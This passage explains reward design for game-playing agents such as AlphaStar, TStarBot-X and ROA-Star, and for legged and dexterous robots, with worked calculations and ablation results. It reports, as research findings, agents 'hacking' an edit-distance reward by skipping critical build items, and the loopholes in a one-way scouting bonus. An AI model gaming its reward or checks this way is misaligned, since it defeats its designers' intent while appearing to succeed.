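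Vinyals and colleagues left out the discount so that the reward would match the goal of winning. A discount favors quick wins over slow ones and slow losses over quick ones. Suppose an early attack wins 60% of games after 1,000 actions, while a patient strategy wins 70% after 3,000. Without a discount, the early attack is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 and the patient strategy 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. At γ = 0.999, a result keeps about 37% of its value after 1,000 actions and 5% after 3,000. The early attack is then worth 0.074 and the patient strategy 0.020, so the agent learns the strategy that wins less often.

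Credit assignment is hard without a discount or intermediate rewards, so AlphaStar relied on a value function, a part of the network that predicts the reward still to come, to evaluate actions before the game ended. During training, DeepMind also gave the value function the opponent's observations. In a test against fixed opponents, agents trained this way won 82% of games, compared with 22% for agents whose value function received only their own observations. The finished agent doesn't use the value function when it plays, so the extra input didn't reveal hidden units to it during games.

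### The strategy statistic z

DeepMind extracted a summary of each player's strategy, called z, from replays of human games. One part of z is the build order, a list of the first 20 buildings and units the player made. The other part, the cumulative statistics, records which units, buildings, effects and upgrades were present during the game.

The network receives z as an extra input, so a single network can learn many strategies and play the one z describes. During reinforcement learning, DeepMind trained its main agents, the ones it meant to keep, partly with a z drawn at random from human games and partly without a z, which left them free to choose their own strategy. AlphaStar also played its ranked games against people without a z.

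### How the pseudo-rewards work

A main agent that plays with a z can earn pseudo-rewards, which are extra rewards for following z whether or not it wins. They depend on how far the agent's game is from the human game that z describes.

For build orders, DeepMind measured this with the edit distance. In its standard form, this is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one list into another. Here is a short example with Protoss buildings and one unit, the Adept:

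| Position | Human build order | Agent's build order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gateway | Gateway |
| 2 | Assimilator | Assimilator |
| 3 | Assimilator | Gateway |
| 4 | Gateway | Cybernetics Core |
| 5 | Cybernetics Core | Stargate |
| 6 | Stargate | Adept |

The lists differ at four of the six positions, but only because the agent skipped the second Assimilator, which left room for an Adept at the end. Inserting the missing Assimilator and deleting the Adept turns the agent's list into the human one, so the edit distance is 2. Edit distance counts a skipped building once, while a comparison by position would count it again at every later step.

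For the cumulative statistics, DeepMind used the Hamming distance, the number of positions at which two equal-length lists differ. Suppose the lists record whether a player ever had a Stalker, an Adept, a Stargate, a Void Ray and a Dark Shrine. If the human's list is yes, yes, yes, yes, no and the agent's is yes, yes, no, no, yes, the distance is 3. The order in which a player built things doesn't affect the distance, because the statistics record only whether each one appeared.

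Each type of pseudo-reward is active with probability 25% and is zero otherwise, so an agent can receive a z and get no reward for following one or more parts of it.

DeepMind also trained a separate value function for each pseudo-reward and computed a separate loss (the quantity that training reduces) for each. This probably made learning easier, because the prediction of who will win doesn't have to change with the pseudo-rewards that happen to be active. The overall loss is a weighted sum of these losses and several others, so DeepMind still had to choose weights. In a basic policy-gradient algorithm, an action becomes more likely in proportion to G − V, the amount by which the return exceeds the value function's prediction. With two rewards, the weighted total is

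w₁(G₁ − V₁) + w₂(G₂ − V₂) = (w₁G₁ + w₂G₂) − (w₁V₁ + w₂V₂)

The right-hand side is what the algorithm would use if it trained on a single reward, w₁r₁ + w₂r₂. AlphaStar's algorithm is more complicated, but its designers faced a similar choice about how much following a human strategy should count compared with winning.

### Two other uses of human games

DeepMind first trained the network to predict human actions in 971,000 replays from players in the top 22%, then trained it further on 16,000 winning games by much stronger players. The resulting agent ranked above 84% of human players without having learned from any reward, and DeepMind used it as the starting point for reinforcement learning.

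During reinforcement learning, DeepMind also penalized the agent whenever its action probabilities differed from those of this supervised agent. The penalty is a Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. Suppose the supervised agent chooses an air unit 10% of the time and a ground unit 90% of the time, and the new agent's probability of choosing air has fallen to 1%. If the formula weights each choice by the supervised agent's probability, the divergence is

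0.1 × ln(0.1 / 0.01) + 0.9 × ln(0.9 / 0.99) ≈ 0.14

When the agent's probability of choosing air units is 0.1%, the penalty is about 0.37, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. The agent can still learn to favor ground units, but the growing penalty discourages it from giving up air units entirely. DeepMind put this penalty in the loss, not in the reward, but its effect resembles that of a style term in a reward because it penalizes the agent for acting unlike a person.

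Air units also show why an agent that explores at random would struggle. Suppose an agent fights well on the ground and wins half its games. If it spends resources on a Stargate, which produces air units, it has a smaller army and wins less often. If it then builds air units and controls them badly, it may do even worse. Air units become useful only once the agent has learned to build them at the right time and fight with them, which takes a precise sequence of actions over thousands of steps. Every partial attempt lowers the win rate, so training on wins alone steers the agent away from air units before it can learn to use them.

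Human data helps at each stage. The agent starts out with some ability to use air units, the KL penalty discourages it from losing that ability, and a z from a human air strategy rewards it for building air units even in games it loses. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), the post that announced the Grandmaster result, says a system has "almost no chance" of developing successful strategies in this game without some prior knowledge.

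### What happened without the human data

Vinyals and colleagues tested the uses of human data in a smaller experiment. The agents played only Protoss against Protoss on one map, and reinforcement learning stopped after 10¹⁰ steps, about 5% of what a main agent received in the full training run. Each agent played half of its games against its current self and half against its past versions.

DeepMind measured playing strength with Elo ratings, the kind used in chess. A program that never acts is rated 0, the game's "very easy" built-in opponent is rated 418, and its "elite" one is rated 603. Each rating comes from 11,000 games against a varied set of test agents, some of which DeepMind had trained to play particular strategies.

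| Version | Elo | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning with no human data | 149 | |
| Imitation of human games only | 936 | +787 |
| Reinforcement learning starting from the imitation agent | 1,020 | +84 |
| The same, with the KL penalty | 1,400 | +380 |
| The same, with z | 1,540 | +140 |

The agent with no human data was much weaker than the "very easy" opponent. Imitation accounts for most of the difference between that agent and the full method. Reinforcement learning without the KL penalty added only 84 points to imitation, and including the penalty added another 380. Under the formula Vinyals and colleagues used to convert ratings into win rates, an agent with a 380-point lead wins about 83% of games, and one with a 140-point lead wins about 64%.

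The last row is the only evidence here about the pseudo-rewards, and it doesn't isolate their effect. Adding z gives the agent both an extra input and a reward for following it, and the figure has no version with only one of them. The KL penalty, which was added earlier, also preserves human strategies, so z might have added more than 140 points if DeepMind had introduced it first. The effect of the pseudo-rewards could also be larger or smaller in a run twenty times as long.

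The experiment also doesn't show that StarCraft II requires human data, because the agent that scored 149 lacked both human games and hand-written progress terms. Vinyals and colleagues didn't test a reward like OpenAI Five's, with points for resources and enemy losses, so the comparison doesn't show whether such terms could have replaced the replays. OpenAI's Dota 2 agent learned much more from wins alone than this agent did, but the two experiments differ in game, algorithm and amount of training.

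### Opponents and action limits

The choice of opponents also guided AlphaStar. DeepMind trained its agents in a league, a growing collection of current agents and frozen copies of earlier ones. The league included exploiters, which were trained to find weaknesses. Main exploiters played against the main agents, and league exploiters played against the whole league. Main agents played more often against opponents that tended to beat them, so the league worked as a curriculum.

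In the same small set-up, adding main exploiters raised the main agent's rating from 1,540 to 1,693, and also adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824. The total gain of 284 points is about twice the gain from z.

A limit on the agent's speed also helped. DeepMind allowed at most 22 actions in any five seconds to keep matches fair to people. When it doubled the limit, the agent's rating fell from 1,540 to 1,411. Vinyals and colleagues suggest that faster agents may have focused more on refining their control of individual units than on learning varied strategies.

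### Individual objectives in the January 2019 version

An earlier version of AlphaStar, which played only Protoss against Protoss, used extra objectives differently. In December 2018 it beat two professional players, TLO and MaNa, 5–0 each. According to DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), the January post about those matches, each agent in the league had its own learning objective. One agent might have to beat a single competitor, while another had to beat a range of competitors by building more of a particular unit. DeepMind called such preferences "internal motivations" and adjusted the objectives during training.

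The purpose was to keep the league diverse, which is also one purpose of z. In the later version, the types of agent differ mainly in their opponents and in how often DeepMind resets them to the supervised agent. The main agents get their variety from human games, through z, rather than from a separate preference for each agent.

### TStarBot-X: what if the agent is always paid to imitate?

Researchers at Tencent later rebuilt much of AlphaStar with far less computing power. Their agent, *TStarBot-X* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2020), played only Zerg. They kept the undiscounted win-loss reward and gave the main agent four pseudo-rewards, for build order, units, effects and upgrades. Each pseudo-reward was active with a probability of 25%, as in AlphaStar. The exploiters received only the win-loss reward.

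Han and colleagues noticed that the main agent moved steadily away from human build orders during reinforcement learning, despite the pseudo-rewards and a KL penalty for the first four minutes of each game. In a two-day test with all the pseudo-rewards always on, the agent stayed closer to the human build orders but improved much more slowly and had low win rates against both its past versions and the built-in opponents. They then went back to using the pseudo-rewards 25% of the time.

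This test is better evidence about the pseudo-rewards than AlphaStar's ablation, because it changed how often they were active but kept z as an input. It suggests that following human play too closely can make an agent weaker. But the test was short, and it didn't include a case with z as an input and the pseudo-rewards switched off.

Z also lost much of its influence. Late in training, giving TStarBot-X different human strategies hardly changed how it played. To see whether the same had happened to AlphaStar, Han and colleagues counted the units in replays of its games against people. In Zerg against Zerg, it seemed to build only four kinds of unit besides workers. This could mean that it had stopped exploring other strategies, or that the best strategy in those games needs only a few kinds of unit.

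Agents trained with a close copy of AlphaStar's method but less computing power settled on one of two early attacks within days. Han and colleagues responded with more hand-coding, most of it outside the reward. They trained some exploiters to start from particular strategies in human games. They also wrote rules for a few critical situations, such as preparing anti-air units after seeing an enemy air force, and added a loss that pushed the agent toward the choice each rule specified. After 57 days of training, the resulting agent, TStarBot-X, beat two Grandmaster players 7–0 and 4–1.

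### ROA-Star: a reward for scouting

A second Tencent team, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2023), added a new reward term. *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* describes their agent, ROA-Star, which plays Protoss. The team had noticed that AlphaStar rarely scouted effectively and lost to unusual strategies it did not anticipate.

To fix this, they first trained a model on human games to predict what the opponent was hiding: how many units of each kind it had, what it was researching and where it had put important buildings. They then rewarded the agent for actions that made these predictions better. The error at time t is the cross-entropy

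H(t) = −Σ yᵢ log Pᵢ

where yᵢ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and Pᵢ is the probability the model gives to that answer. Every 30 seconds, the agent earns the largest fall in H during that period, or zero if H did not fall. Suppose the opponent has secretly built a Stargate and the model gives this a probability of 20%. The error on that question is −ln 0.2 ≈ 1.61. If a scout finds evidence that raises the probability to 90%, the error falls to about 0.11 and the agent earns 1.5.

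Huang and colleagues don't penalize the agent when its prediction error rises, because prediction naturally gets harder as the game goes on. As in the bicycle example, this one-way bonus means that an agent could in principle get more reward by letting its information go out of date and then scouting again. Some of that is desirable, since good players scout repeatedly.

They tested the change on their own reproduction of AlphaStar. After five days of training, the versions with and without it played against opponents that each used one fixed strategy:

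| Opponent's strategy | Win rate without | Win rate with |
|---|---|---|
| Attack with Void Rays (air units) | 54% | 60% |
| Dark Shrine hidden outside the base | 50% | 56% |
| Stalkers improved at a Twilight Council | 22% | 52% |
| Attack with Disruptors | 48% | 58% |

The average rose from 43.5% to 56.5%, mostly because of the Stalker strategy. The improved agent also found new enemy buildings sooner in a test of 2,000 games. However, it had received both the scouting reward and an extra input summarizing the opponent's likely strategy, so it could have won more often because it scouted more, because it made better use of what it saw, or both.

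The same team found a flaw in AlphaStar's build-order reward. When they gave exploiters unfamiliar strategies to follow, the agents "easily hacked" the edit distance by building the common units in the list and skipping the critical ones. One target build order has 20 items, including a Dark Shrine and the two Dark Templars it unlocks. An agent that builds everything except those three items has an edit distance of only 3, even though the strategy depends on them.

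For these exploiters, Huang and colleagues replaced the edit distance with a reward for each correct item up to the first mistake. In this example, the agent would stop earning reward at the eleventh item, the Dark Shrine. They also added a loss that pushed the agent toward the item it had missed. They measured how often an agent built the last item correctly after getting all the earlier ones right. On six difficult build orders, this rate was zero with AlphaStar's pseudo-rewards and between 50% and 80% with the new reward and loss together.

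ROA-Star won 32 of 60 games against three professional players after 50 days of training, and its main agent used less than a quarter as many training steps as AlphaStar's. Some smaller projects returned to hand-written event bonuses. *Applying supervised and reinforcement learning methods to create neural-network-based agents* (2021) describes a StarCraft II agent that received a reward of 0.00003 times the resource cost of the enemy units it killed, or 0.03 for killing units worth 1,000 resources. The coefficients kept the game's result as the dominant part of the reward.

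### Did AlphaStar learn from winning and losing alone?

This accurately describes the exploiters' reward but not their training, because they, like the main agents, started from human play. It is wrong about the main agents' reward, which also included pseudo-rewards.

Vinyals and colleagues contrast AlphaStar with OpenAI Five, which used handcrafted rewards and scripts for some decisions. The contrast is fair in one important respect, since nobody at DeepMind had to decide how many points a mine or an enemy unit was worth, and the network rather than a script determined what to build.

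AlphaStar's designers still used their knowledge of the game. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the statistics in z required domain knowledge, and they picked distance measures to suit those statistics. They decided that the first 20 items of a build order were worth copying, and also chose which players to learn from and how strongly to penalize departures from human play. AlphaStar's only reward for success was winning, but human games supplied much of the kind of guidance that OpenAI wrote by hand for its own agent.

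Vinyals and colleagues note that this approach also works only in domains with a large supply of human demonstrations. Nearly a million suitable recordings of human StarCraft II games existed, but an engineer who wants a new four-legged robot to walk has no comparable set of recordings of experts operating its motors.

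## What do the rewards of sim-to-real walking robots contain?

Engineers who train walking robots usually specify the behavior they want through separate reward terms. They do nearly all the training in simulation, because a robot that learns by trial and error falls often. The reward must therefore produce a controller that also works on the physical robot, a step called sim-to-real transfer that video game agents don't face. In simulation, a robot can learn motions that would damage a real one, such as shaking its motors or stamping its feet, or motions that work only because the simulator gets the physics wrong. Many of the reward terms are meant to prevent such motions.

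### ANYmal in 2019

ANYmal is a four-legged robot the size of a medium dog, with three motors in each leg. In *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots*, Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network to make the robot follow commands for forward speed, sideways speed and turning rate. Training took about four hours on a desktop computer and covered nine days of simulated time.

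They wrote the reward as eight costs. Two depend on how far the body's linear and angular velocities are from the command. The other six penalize:

- motor torque
- joint speed
- feet that swing at a height other than 7 cm
- feet that slide while they touch the ground
- a tilted body
- abrupt changes in torque

An episode also ended, with 1 subtracted from the reward, if the body hit the ground or a joint passed its limit. The designers phased in the six penalties during training, because the robot learned to stand still when the penalties were heavy from the start.

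The two tracking terms don't use the error directly. They pass it through a bounded curve,

K(x) = 1 / (eˣ + 2 + e⁻ˣ)

where x is the error times a constant. The curve is 0.25 when there is no error and falls toward zero as the error grows. Hwangbo and colleagues explain that an ordinary error cost is very high early in training, when the robot tracks badly, so it does better to fall and end the episode, like a robot that receives −1 per step. With the bounded curve, a large error earns almost nothing but also costs nothing, so bad tracking no longer gives the robot a reason to fall.

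The team tested the controller on the real robot against the best existing controller for ANYmal, which engineers had built from a mathematical model of the robot's motion. Over 30 seconds of random commands, the learned controller's average speed error was 0.143 m/s, against 0.231 m/s for the older one. (The paper lists the older controller's error as 95% higher, but these averages give 62%.) The learned controller also used less torque, 8.2 newton-metres against 11.7, and less power, 78 watts against 97. A second controller, trained with the same cost terms for speed, reached 1.5 m/s and beat the robot's record by 25%. A third got the robot back on its feet from all nine fallen positions the team tried, including one nearly upside down.

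Hwangbo and colleagues report that someone who understands both the task and reinforcement learning needs about two days to design and tune the costs and starting positions for walking. Fall recovery took about a week and ended up with 11 costs. The team struggled to write costs that prevented hard impacts, fast leg swings and collisions with fragile parts, and had to adjust them several times, though getting the robot to stand up was no harder than the other tasks. The person who did this work had never used a real robot before. They say a conventional controller typically takes months for each new maneuver.

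Those estimates leave out the work on the simulator, which the reward depended on. The team recorded less than four minutes of data from the robot's motors and trained a small network to predict the torque that each command would produce. When they trained controllers in the same way with simpler motor models, the real robot shook its limbs violently and could not take one step without falling, even though they had tuned one of those models by hand for more than a week.

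### The nine-term template

In *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021) simulated 4,096 robots at once on a single graphics card, which cut training to under 20 minutes, even for stairs and rough ground. This speed let them try many versions of the set-up and keep only the parts they considered essential, which left a reward of nine terms.

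Most current rewards for four-legged robots still follow this pattern. Isaac Lab, NVIDIA's software for training robots, includes a default reward for each of several commercial robots, and *Morphology-Conditioned World Model for Cross-Embodiment Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2026) lists the weights. Here are the 2021 weights beside the defaults for a newer ANYmal and for Unitree's Go2, a much smaller robot.

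| Term | ANYmal C, 2021 | ANYmal-D, 2026 | Go2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking of commanded linear velocity | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Tracking of commanded turning rate | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Foot air time | 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Vertical velocity, squared | −4 | −2 | −2 |
| Roll and pitch rates, squared | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Body tilt, squared | None | −5 | −2.5 |
| Joint torques, squared | −0.00002 | −0.000025 | −0.0002 |
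| Joint accelerations, squared | −0.001 (also covers joint speeds) | −0.00000025 | −0.00000025 |
| Action rate (change in the commanded joint positions), squared | −0.25 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Collisions | −0.001 | −1 | None |

The terms have changed little since 2021, but some weights have changed a great deal. The collision weight is now a thousand times larger, and the joint-acceleration weight is 4,000 times smaller. The published 2021 table probably misprints the joint-acceleration weight, 0.001, or leaves out a scaling factor. If each of the 12 joints accelerates at 100 rad/s², the squares add up to 120,000. The penalty would then be 120, while the reward for perfect tracking is at most 1.5. At the current weight, the penalty for the same motion is 0.03.

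None of the nine terms specifies a gait, yet the robots always learned to trot. They also often dragged a leg or carried the body too high or too low, and Rudin and colleagues had to tune the reward weights before the controller could run on the real robot. The reward worked unchanged for an older ANYmal and for one carrying an arm. For Unitree's A1, which weighs a quarter as much, the researchers reduced the torque penalties and changed the motor settings and default joint positions. Cassie, a two-legged robot, needed an extra reward for standing on one foot before it would walk.

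### What each term prevents

The survey *Learning-based legged locomotion; state of the art and future perspectives* (Ha, Lee and colleagues, 2024) lists 11 physical quantities that designers commonly put in these rewards. It also states that there are no general rules for choosing the terms. Most terms are easiest to understand by looking at the fault that appears when they are left out.

| Term | Fault it prevents | What it mainly serves |
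|---|---|---|
| Velocity tracking | Ignoring the command | Task |
| Vertical velocity, roll and pitch rates | Bouncing and rocking | Task and looks |
| Body tilt and height | Leaning or crouching | Task and looks |
| Foot clearance | Tripping over low obstacles | Task |
| Collisions | Scraping the knees or shins | Task and hardware |
| Torque | Overloaded motors and wasted energy | Hardware |
| Joint limits | Legs hitting their mechanical stops | Hardware |
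| Foot force | Stamping | Hardware |
| Joint acceleration | Jerky leg movements | Hardware and transfer |
| Action rate | Vibration | Hardware and transfer |
| Foot slip | Skating instead of stepping | Transfer |
| Foot air time | Shuffling with tiny steps | Looks |
| Joint deviation | Splayed legs or odd arm positions | Looks |

The action-rate penalty, which discourages abrupt changes in commands, helps with transfer by keeping the robot within the range where the simulation is accurate. Hwangbo and colleagues' motor model used readings taken 0.01 seconds apart, so it could miss what a motor does when commands change faster than about 100 times a second. A controller that vibrated its joints that fast would rely on the least accurate part of the simulation. The slip penalty probably works in a similar way. A robot that slides its feet needs the real floor to be about as slippery as the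 simulated one, and planting them makes the exact friction matter less.

Designers often add hardware terms after something goes wrong. Dowdy and Chagas Vaz (2026), in *Isaac Sim-to-Real*, trained Unitree's Go1 with 19 terms and explain why they added several of them. In earlier attempts the robot's joints reached their limits for a single time step, so they added a penalty with a weight of −100. Its shins scraped the ground when it walked backward, so they penalized contact at the calves and thighs. They also penalized force on the feet, to soften the landings and reduce the risk of damage. The finished controller tracked commands about as well as the one Unitree supplies, and the robot stayed up when someone kicked it three times. But they don't report removing terms one at a time, so the effect of each term wasn't measured.

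Heavier robots need more care with impacts. TOCABI is a humanoid that is 180 cm tall and weighs 100 kg. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (Cha, Cha and colleagues, 2026) penalizes the robot's landings when the force on a foot exceeds 1,100 newtons, about 12% more than its weight. A separate term penalizes a foot still moving faster than 1.5 m/s when within 10 cm of the ground.

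The air-time term is the least intuitive. When a foot lands, the standard version adds the foot's time in the air, minus 0.5 seconds, to the reward. Rudin and colleagues included it to encourage longer steps, which look better. A step of 0.6 seconds adds 0.1, but a step of 0.3 seconds subtracts 0.2, and a foot that never leaves the ground adds nothing. Until the robot can take steps longer than half a second, this term therefore slightly favors not stepping at all. Dowdy and Chagas Vaz set the threshold at 0.175 seconds, which lets much shorter steps earn a reward. In *SSR* (2026), which trains a humanoid for difficult terrain, a term of the same name does the opposite, penalizing steps that keep a foot in the air for more than 0.4 seconds.

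Designers also disagree about what a term is for. Rudin and colleagues say they penalize torque, acceleration and action changes to get smoother, more natural motion. Cha and colleagues penalize energy use, jerky actions and heavy impacts to help with transfer. These penalties have both effects, since a motion that puts less strain on the motors often looks calmer too.

### One time step in numbers

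Suppose a Go2 has a command to walk forward at 1 m/s without turning, and it walks fairly well. Its tracking terms have the form

weight × exp(−error² / σ²)

where σ sets how quickly the reward falls as the error grows. *Bridging the Gap* (2026) uses σ = 0.5 for this robot, with the same tracking weights as Isaac Lab, so σ² = 0.25. Here is what the robot earns in one time step with the default weights.

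| Term | What the robot is doing | Calculation | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear velocity | Moving 0.2 m/s too slowly | 1.5 × exp(−0.2² / 0.25) | 1.278 |
| Turning rate | Turning at 0.1 rad/s | 0.75 × exp(−0.1² / 0.25) | 0.721 |
| Foot air time | Landing one foot after 0.3 s | 0.25 × (0.3 − 0.5) | −0.050 |
| Vertical velocity | Rising at 0.1 m/s | −2 × 0.1² | −0.020 |
| Roll and pitch rates | Rocking at 0.3 and 0.4 rad/s | −0.05 × (0.3² + 0.4²) | −0.013 |
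| Body tilt | Leaning by 3°, whose sine is about 0.05 | −2.5 × 0.05² | −0.006 |
| Torque | Using 5 newton-metres at each of 12 joints | −0.0002 × 12 × 5² | −0.060 |
| Joint acceleration | Accelerating each joint at 100 rad/s² | −0.00000025 × 12 × 100² | −0.030 |
| Action rate | Changing each action by 0.25 | −0.01 × 12 × 0.25² | −0.008 |
| **Total** | | | **1.81** |

The training code usually multiplies the total by the length of the time step, 0.02 seconds, which doesn't affect the balance between terms.

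A term's weight is a poor indicator of the size of its penalty. Torque has one of the smallest weights here but the largest penalty, because the squared torques add up to 300. Vertical velocity has a weight 10,000 times larger, but its penalty is a third as large.

The penalties equal only 9% of the robot's tracking reward, but they can still determine which gait it learns. A second gait might track the command perfectly but use twice the torque, three times the joint acceleration and four times the change in each action. It would earn the full 2.25 for tracking and lose 0.72 in penalties, for a total of 1.53. The first, smoother gait earns more than that, even though it is 20% too slow.

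### Why a robot may stand still when told to walk slowly

The same exponential creates a problem at low speeds. If the robot has a command to walk at 0.3 m/s and doesn't move, its error is 0.3 m/s, and it keeps

exp(−0.3² / 0.25) = exp(−0.36) ≈ 0.70

or about 70% of the reward for tracking linear velocity. It also gets the full reward for turning, since the command was not to turn.

| Commanded speed | Share of the linear tracking reward kept by standing still | Total for a Go2 standing still |
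|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m/s | 96% | 2.19 |
| 0.3 m/s | 70% | 1.80 |
| 0.5 m/s | 37% | 1.30 |
| 1.0 m/s | 2% | 0.78 |

These totals leave out a few hundredths of a point for the torque needed to stand. At 0.3 m/s, standing still earns more than the violent gait above, which gets 1.53 even with perfect tracking. The smooth gait would earn about 2.06 with perfect tracking. A robot that has already learned to walk smoothly therefore earns more by walking, but one whose first attempts are rough earns more by standing, and may never practise walking enough to find the smooth gait.

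Commands for faster walking discourage the robot from standing still. In the Isaac Lab set-up, the forward and sideways commands each range from −1 to 1 m/s. If they are spread evenly over that range, a robot that never moves collects on average only about 19% of the linear tracking reward, so it can earn much more by learning to walk. But the network also receives the command as an input, so it can learn to walk when the command is fast and stand when it is slow.

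Designers can make the curve narrower, so that standing still earns less. Cha and colleagues divide the squared error by 0.15 instead of 0.25. When the commanded speed is 0.3 m/s, this lowers the share for standing still to 55%. But a narrow curve is nearly flat far from the target. At an error of 1 m/s their robot gets about 0.1% of the reward, so a small improvement there hardly changes its score. A wider curve gives more reward for standing still, and one reward from 2025, which doesn't divide the squared error at all, gives 91%. The ANYmal reward from 2019 has a different formula but gives 71%, almost the same as the standard one.

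Another option is to add a term. *STEP* (2026), a controller for humanoids, includes an extra penalty for turning errors that exceed both 0.1 rad/s and half the commanded rate. A robot that stands still when told to turn at 0.4 rad/s earns 0.53 points from the tracking term but loses 0.2 to the penalty.

### How current rewards compare

He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used the reward with the undivided error in *Attention-Based Map Encoding for Learning Generalized Legged Locomotion* to train ANYmal-D and a humanoid, GR-1, to cross gaps, stepping stones and beams 19 cm wide. They report 14 reward terms for ANYmal-D and 16 for GR-1. The GR-1 total counts joint acceleration and torque twice each because different groups of joints have separate entries. Late in training, they added two penalties for ANYmal-D and one for GR-1 to keep the joints still while the robot stands, which improved transfer.

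Papers differ in how they divide a reward into terms. He and colleagues use one term for the tilt of GR-1's torso, pelvis and feet. *Towards Miniature Humanoid Tele-Loco-Manipulation Using Virtual Reality and Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which trains a small humanoid that a person can also operate remotely, has one term for the tilt of the body and another for the tilt of the feet. So the last column below counts the terms in every reward by the same rule. A measurement counts once even if the designers apply it separately to several joints, body parts or directions. The count includes any penalty for ending an episode and leaves out terms added in a later stage of training.

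| Robot | Source of the reward | Terms as listed | Terms by one rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANYmal | Hwangbo and colleagues, 2019 | 8 | 9 |
| ANYmal C | Rudin and colleagues, 2021 | 9 | 9 |
| ANYmal-D | He and colleagues, 2025 | 14 | 14 |
| GR-1 (humanoid) | He and colleagues, 2025 | 16 | 14 |
| Unitree A1, Go1, Go2 and B2 | Isaac Lab defaults, 2026 | 9 | 9 |
| ANYmal B, C and D | Isaac Lab defaults, 2026 | 10 | 10 |
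| Spot | Isaac Lab defaults, 2026 | 15 | 15 |
| Unitree Go1 | Dowdy and Chagas Vaz, 2026 | 19 | 18 |
| TOCABI (humanoid) | Cha and colleagues, 2026 | 21 | 18 |

By the same rule, the miniature humanoid's reward has 15 terms instead of the 16 listed.

Newer rewards are not always longer. The default for Unitree's robots has nine terms, as many as ANYmal's reward in 2021. The longer rewards are mostly for humanoids or for robots whose designers wanted a particular gait. The default for Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot, gives its largest weight to a term for moving the legs in a trotting rhythm. Dowdy and Chagas Vaz also give a gait term the largest positive weight in their reward for the Go1, although Rudin and colleagues got a trot without one.

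Humanoids have faults that four-legged robots don't. To prevent hopping, GR-1's reward penalizes having both feet off the ground. It also penalizes moving the arms too far from their resting position. TOCABI's reward has four terms for placing and turning its feet to follow a path, which a hand-written rule computes from the commanded speed. When Cha and colleagues trained without the path, the robot moved jerkily and balanced poorly, especially when told to walk sideways. This is one of the few direct tests of such terms, but it removed the whole path at once, so it doesn't show which of the four terms mattered. Rewards for copying recorded human movements can have fewer terms. *Scaling Behavior Foundation Model for Humanoid Robots* (2026) uses eight.

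Raw weights can also mislead when each group of terms has its own weight. *SSR* multiplies its locomotion terms by 1, its foothold terms by 0.25 and its style terms by 0.2. A style term with a listed weight of 1 therefore counts only a fifth as much as a locomotion term with the same listed weight.

A reward tuned for one robot often doesn't suit another. *Morphology-Conditioned World Model for Cross-Embodiment Quadrupedal Locomotion* trains a single network to control eight four-legged robots, using four sets of reward weights: one for the three ANYmals, one for Unitree's three small robots, one for its larger B2 and one for Spot. The small robots' torque weight is ten times the B2's. The penalty grows with the square of torque, so with the same weight, a robot that needs three times the torque for the same gait would receive nine times the penalty. Spot earns about 350 points per episode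 and ANYmal-D about 25, so the network would learn mostly from Spot if the training code didn't rescale each robot's rewards.

In *HORIZON*, Bai, Lu and colleagues (2026) wanted one controller for many robot bodies, including ones their software generated. They list 14 reward terms, or 13 by the rule above. To let heavy and light robots share one set of reward weights, they divide joint power by the robot's mass and use scaled versions of torque and joint acceleration.

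## Which other agents needed many terms, and which needed few?

The walking robots in the previous section had between 9 and 18 reward terms, and OpenAI Five had 21. AlphaZero, a program that plays board games, had one. Other well-known agents fall between these extremes, and comparing their tasks helps explain why some agents need more terms than others.

### AlphaZero: the result and nothing else

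DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) by playing against itself. Its reward is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, describes how AlphaZero used a single architecture to become stronger than the other leading programs in all three games.

The designers could have added progress terms for chess, since conventional programs had long counted pieces and checked the king's safety. They had much less to draw on for Go, which, according to *Learning to Play*, is so subtle that no scientist had found heuristics that worked.

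AlphaZero could learn from such a sparse reward partly because it searches. Before each move it uses the game's rules to look ahead through possible continuations, and training pushes the network toward the moves the search rated best. Every move therefore gets its own correction, which makes credit assignment much easier. The search can also be fairly small. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) lists 80,000 chess positions per second for AlphaZero and 70 million for Stockfish, the conventional program it played against. But this method needs an exact, fast model of the game, and is much harder to use when players can't see each other's moves and a game lasts thousands of steps.

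### Dactyl: three terms for a robot hand

OpenAI's Dactyl turns a block in the palm of a five-fingered robot hand. When the block reaches a target orientation, the system gets a new target, and the attempt continues until the hand drops the block. In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues, 2018), the reward at each step is

r = d(before) − d(after)

where d is the angle between the block's orientation and the target. The hand also earns 5 for reaching a target and loses 20 for dropping the block. The gains and losses from rocking the block to and fro cancel, as they do in the repaired bicycle reward.

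None of these terms refers to fingers, grip or smoothness, but the hand learned to pivot the block between two fingertips, pass it from finger to finger and use gravity to help move it. In ten trials on the real robot, each capped at 50 targets, it reached a median of 13 in a row before failing. The median in simulation was 50.

The designers put most of their effort into the simulation. They randomly varied friction, mass, motor strength and many other properties, and added effects that the simulator lacked, such as delays. Removing all of this randomization lowered the median on the real robot from 13 to 0, and removing only the variation in physics lowered it to 2. With the randomization, the hand needed about 100 years of simulated experience instead of 3.

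The hand often broke during experiments. The joint that tilts the wrist broke most often and was also the joint most often involved in drops. The designers of a walking robot would probably have added a regularization term, such as a torque penalty. Andrychowicz and colleagues instead restricted the robot's actions by training a second version with that joint locked, and its median was 28.5.

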